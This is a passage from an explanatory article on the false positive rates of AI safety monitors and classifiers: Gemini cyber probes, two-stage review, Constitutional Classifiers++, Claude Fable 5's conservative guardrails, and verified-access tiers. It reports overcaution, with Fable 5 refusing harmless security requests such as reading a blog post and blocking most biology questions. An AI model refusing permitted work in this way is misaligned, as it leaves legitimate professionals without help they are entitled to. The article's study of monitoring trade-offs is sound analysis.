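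The formula fails even when the mix of users stays the same, because the developer has to estimate $f$ from a sample. If the true false positive rate is 1% and the sample contains 100,000 labelled harmless texts, the 95% margin of error on the prevalence is about 690 requests per million. Reducing the margin to 10 per million would take roughly 480 million labelled texts. Correcting separately for each group of users would account for changes in the mix, but would require an equally precise false positive rate for every group.

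### Google DeepMind's cyber probes

The published figures from deployed systems come from trained probes and classifiers, not from hazard-domain feature families. They show how developers handle false alarms in practice, but not how accurate an aggregate of those features would be.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which Google DeepMind released in January 2026, has unusually useful test data because it separates harmless security prompts from other harmless prompts. Security experts chose and labelled the short security prompts, which include questions about historical breaches, requests to check code for flaws, and queries from people on educational security platforms. The team also generated longer conversations that discuss security without becoming malicious. The table compares the probe the team selected for further study with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received written instructions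 to classify the same prompts.

| Harmless test prompts | Flagged by the probe | Flagged by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short security prompts | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Security conversations with several turns | 11.48% | 19.67% |

Both classifiers missed 8.58% of short attack prompts. The security sets were probably small, since the percentages fit 149 short prompts and 61 conversations. At those sizes, the probe's 95% intervals are about 4% to 12% for short prompts and about 6% to 22% for conversations.

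The false positive rate differs between ordinary and security prompts partly because the team considers occasional flags on security prompts acceptable. The combined error score it used to compare classifiers gives a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 to a missed-attack rate, and 2 to the false positive rate on harmless security prompts. The probe was trained on such prompts, but the validation data used to set its threshold contained none, so that step did not penalize a threshold that would often flag security professionals' harmless prompts.

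These results come from test sets, and the paper gives no false positive rate for live Gemini traffic. If the same rates held there, a million harmless requests, 2% of them short security prompts and the rest ordinary coding prompts, would produce about 8,200 false alarms. Security users would receive 16% of these, eight times their share of requests, though this is less lopsided than in the invented example.

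### Two-stage review

Running a large model over every request is expensive, so developers often screen all traffic with a cheap monitor and send only some of it to a slower one. In Google DeepMind's version, the first monitor is a probe. Its result is final when its score is very high or very low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the uncertain cases. This combination had a lower error score than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap for most of the settings.

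A second stage can also reduce false alarms. If a system requires both stages to flag a request, its false positive rate is

$$f_{\text{both}} = f_1 \times P(\text{second stage flags} \mid \text{request is harmless and first stage flagged it})$$

The second factor equals the second stage's ordinary false positive rate only if the two stages make independent mistakes. Suppose both stages have the rates from the invented example, 20% for security professionals and 0.1% for everyone else.

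| How the two stages' mistakes are related | False alarms per million harmless requests |
|---|---|
| Independent across all requests | 25 |
| Independent within each group of users | 801 |
| Exactly the same requests | 4,980 |

Multiplying the two stages' overall false positive rates gives 25 false alarms. But if both stages misclassify security questions more often than other questions, the system raises 801, even when their mistakes within each group are independent. Professionals receive 800 of these. The two-stage system lowers their false positive rate from 20% to 4%, but it eliminates almost all false alarms for everyone else.

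The Gemini results suggest that this happens in practice, since the probe and Flash both did much worse on security prompts than on ordinary coding. Requiring both to flag a short security prompt would give a false positive rate of about 0.9% if their mistakes were independent, and 6.7% if Flash also flagged every prompt that the probe wrongly flagged. The paper does not report how much their mistakes overlap.

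As with features, requiring two stages to agree also misses a larger share of hazardous requests. If each stage detects 90% of hazardous requests and the stages' misses are independent, both will flag 81%.

A second stage is most useful when it has information that the first lacks. Another model that reads the same virology lecture may well make the same mistake, and so may a human reviewer who sees only the text. A reviewer who can also see that the account belongs to a university hospital has a better chance of judging the lecture correctly.

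### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic uses two stages for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, a linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The final score combines the two:

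$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The team ran the system in the background on real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a million requests would produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags.

The 0.05% includes correct flags as well as false alarms, so the false positive rate on this traffic can't have been much higher than 0.05%. That is a strong result, about a twentieth of the 1% in the first example, but the paper does not report how many of the flags were correct. If 10 requests in a million were hazardous and the system caught 9 of them, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

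Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for an earlier system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured the 0.38% as the increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations. The earlier figure also counts conversations, while the new one counts queries, and a conversation with many queries has more chances to trigger a refusal. A table in the newer paper gives a closer comparison, with refusal rates on production traffic of 0.073% for the team's own implementation of the earlier design, 0.038% and 0.036% for two intermediate designs, and 0.050% for the final one. By this measure, the final system reduces refusals only modestly. Its bigger advantages are that it needs much less compute and is harder to bypass.

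Again, the average does not show who receives the flags. Anthropic wants Claude to help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they did not publish the rates. Therefore, nobody outside the company can tell whether toxicology students receive 5 of the 500 flags or 400.

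They also found that the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, which is encouraging for a combined system. But they measured this on attempts to extract harmful answers, so the result suggests that the two stages miss different attacks but does not show that they raise false alarms on different harmless requests.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

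Anthropic accepted many more false alarms for Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. The model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy its abilities into other models. When they flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively, so they would catch some harmless requests.

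This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of queries above. If each session contained 20 requests, each with an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, the classifiers would interrupt about 5% of sessions.

Security researchers complained almost immediately. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team says Fable rejected anything tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Independent testers had similar trouble. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8 in every evaluation it covers, with a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. Complaints and benchmarks do not provide a false positive rate for working professionals, but they are compatible with an average below 5%, since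 a small group can have nearly all its requests flagged without raising the average much.

Anthropic later suspended access to the model and restored it around the start of July with a new cyber classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the bypass technique that had led to US export controls. After restoring the model, Anthropic published the categories its cyber classifiers are supposed to distinguish.

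| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, developing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, security courses | Allow |

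The classifiers also block some requests in the last two categories on purpose. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

These categories show that a false positive rate depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. Anthropic writes that legitimate work in the high-risk category differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorization. Since the classifier usually can't know this, it blocks both. Blocking a hired penetration tester is therefore not a false positive by Anthropic's standard, while Campbell and colleagues counted every refusal at their defensive competition as a mistake. The two standards could give very different rates for the same set of flags.

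Anthropic restricted biology even more, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Users should now get many more answers about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework.

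Anthropic's own measurements suggest that a trained classifier can learn to let through much of everyday medicine and education. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so the company does not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research, and an 85% reduction overall may have meant almost no change for a virologist. Anthropic gives live vaccines as an example of the difficulty, because making one requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

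The cyber restrictions are somewhat narrower on later models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage system for Claude Opus 5 that runs a probe on every request, and it reports fewer cyber fallbacks than with Fable 5. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but still expects Fable 5.1's safeguards to trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

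### Verified access

If the text does not show whether a user has permission, the developer can ask for other evidence. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the cyber safeguards on certain Claude models for approved users. The program has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
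| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

For Red Team Access, an in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An approved tester can still attack a system outside the agreed limits, so the program prohibits some activities in every tier and requires data retention in most cases. Anthropic notes that it also requires human review of automated safety flags by default.

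In the invented example, professionals send 20,000 of a million requests, and those 20,000 produce 4,000 false alarms. If half of the professionals' requests came from verified users whom the monitor no longer flagged, total false alarms would fall from 4,980 to 2,980. The monitor would still flag one in five requests from the remaining professionals.

Verification will be much easier for some applicants than for others. A large company may already have the certificates and published research that Anthropic asks for. A small testing firm without recognized accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. An independent researcher can apply only for Defense Access, must have a paid plan and may need to provide a government identity document and a live photograph. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers may still raise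 false alarms after approval and block work that a tier permits.

Monitoring can also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention for all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly to help it find false positives. Some independent evaluators in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* withheld their own test prompts because of this policy.

### What a noisy score is good enough for

A score with many false alarms can still help a developer decide what to review. In the first example, 10,000 requests chosen at random would contain 0.1 hazardous ones on average, while the roughly 10,000 flagged requests contain 9. Reviewers would find about 90 times as many hazardous requests by reading the flagged ones, although nearly every flag is wrong. Reading them all at three minutes each would take about 500 hours. Users would still get their answers, but reviewers would read thousands of harmless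 and possibly private conversations. If the score mostly tracked technical depth, most of the highest-scoring conversations would also come from specialists.

Blocking is harder to justify because each false alarm immediately affects a user. Let $H$ be the average harm prevented by blocking a hazardous request and $C$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. In the first example, blocking does more good than harm if

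$$9H > 10{,}000\,C$$

so $H$ has to be more than about 1,100 times $C$. For help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, it may easily be. This is essentially the case for Fable 5's broad biology restrictions. For a question about scanning a network, the answer is probably no. Sending a flagged request to a weaker model lowers $C$, but it also lowers $H$ if the weaker model can give useful help. The calculation also treats 10,000 people blocked once as equal to one virologist blocked 10,000 times, which a hospital laboratory might reasonably dispute.

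Suspending accounts for repeated flags would be worse. Suppose a developer suspends any account with three flags in 50 requests. If flags are independent, an ordinary user with a false positive rate of 0.1% has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of suspension, while a security professional with a rate of 20% has a 99.9% chance. Several flags on one account may reflect the user's daily work rather than misuse. Before acting against an account, a developer would need evidence other than the score, such as confirmed misuse or a failed identity check.

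A false trend in a report is harder to notice than a false alarm, because it has no direct effect on users and so none of them complain. A rise of a fifth in cyber misuse flags in a public report could be entirely due to the security company's new subscriptions. To check, the developer could run the same set of matched benign texts through the monitor every month to detect changes in the model or the monitor. It could also report flags separately for each group of users. Reviewers would still need to confirm the flags by hand. If they checked every flag in the two invented months, they would find 9 hazardous requests in each and no increase in misuse. If they checked a random 500 flags each month, they would expect to find about one hazardous request, which is far too few to reveal a trend.
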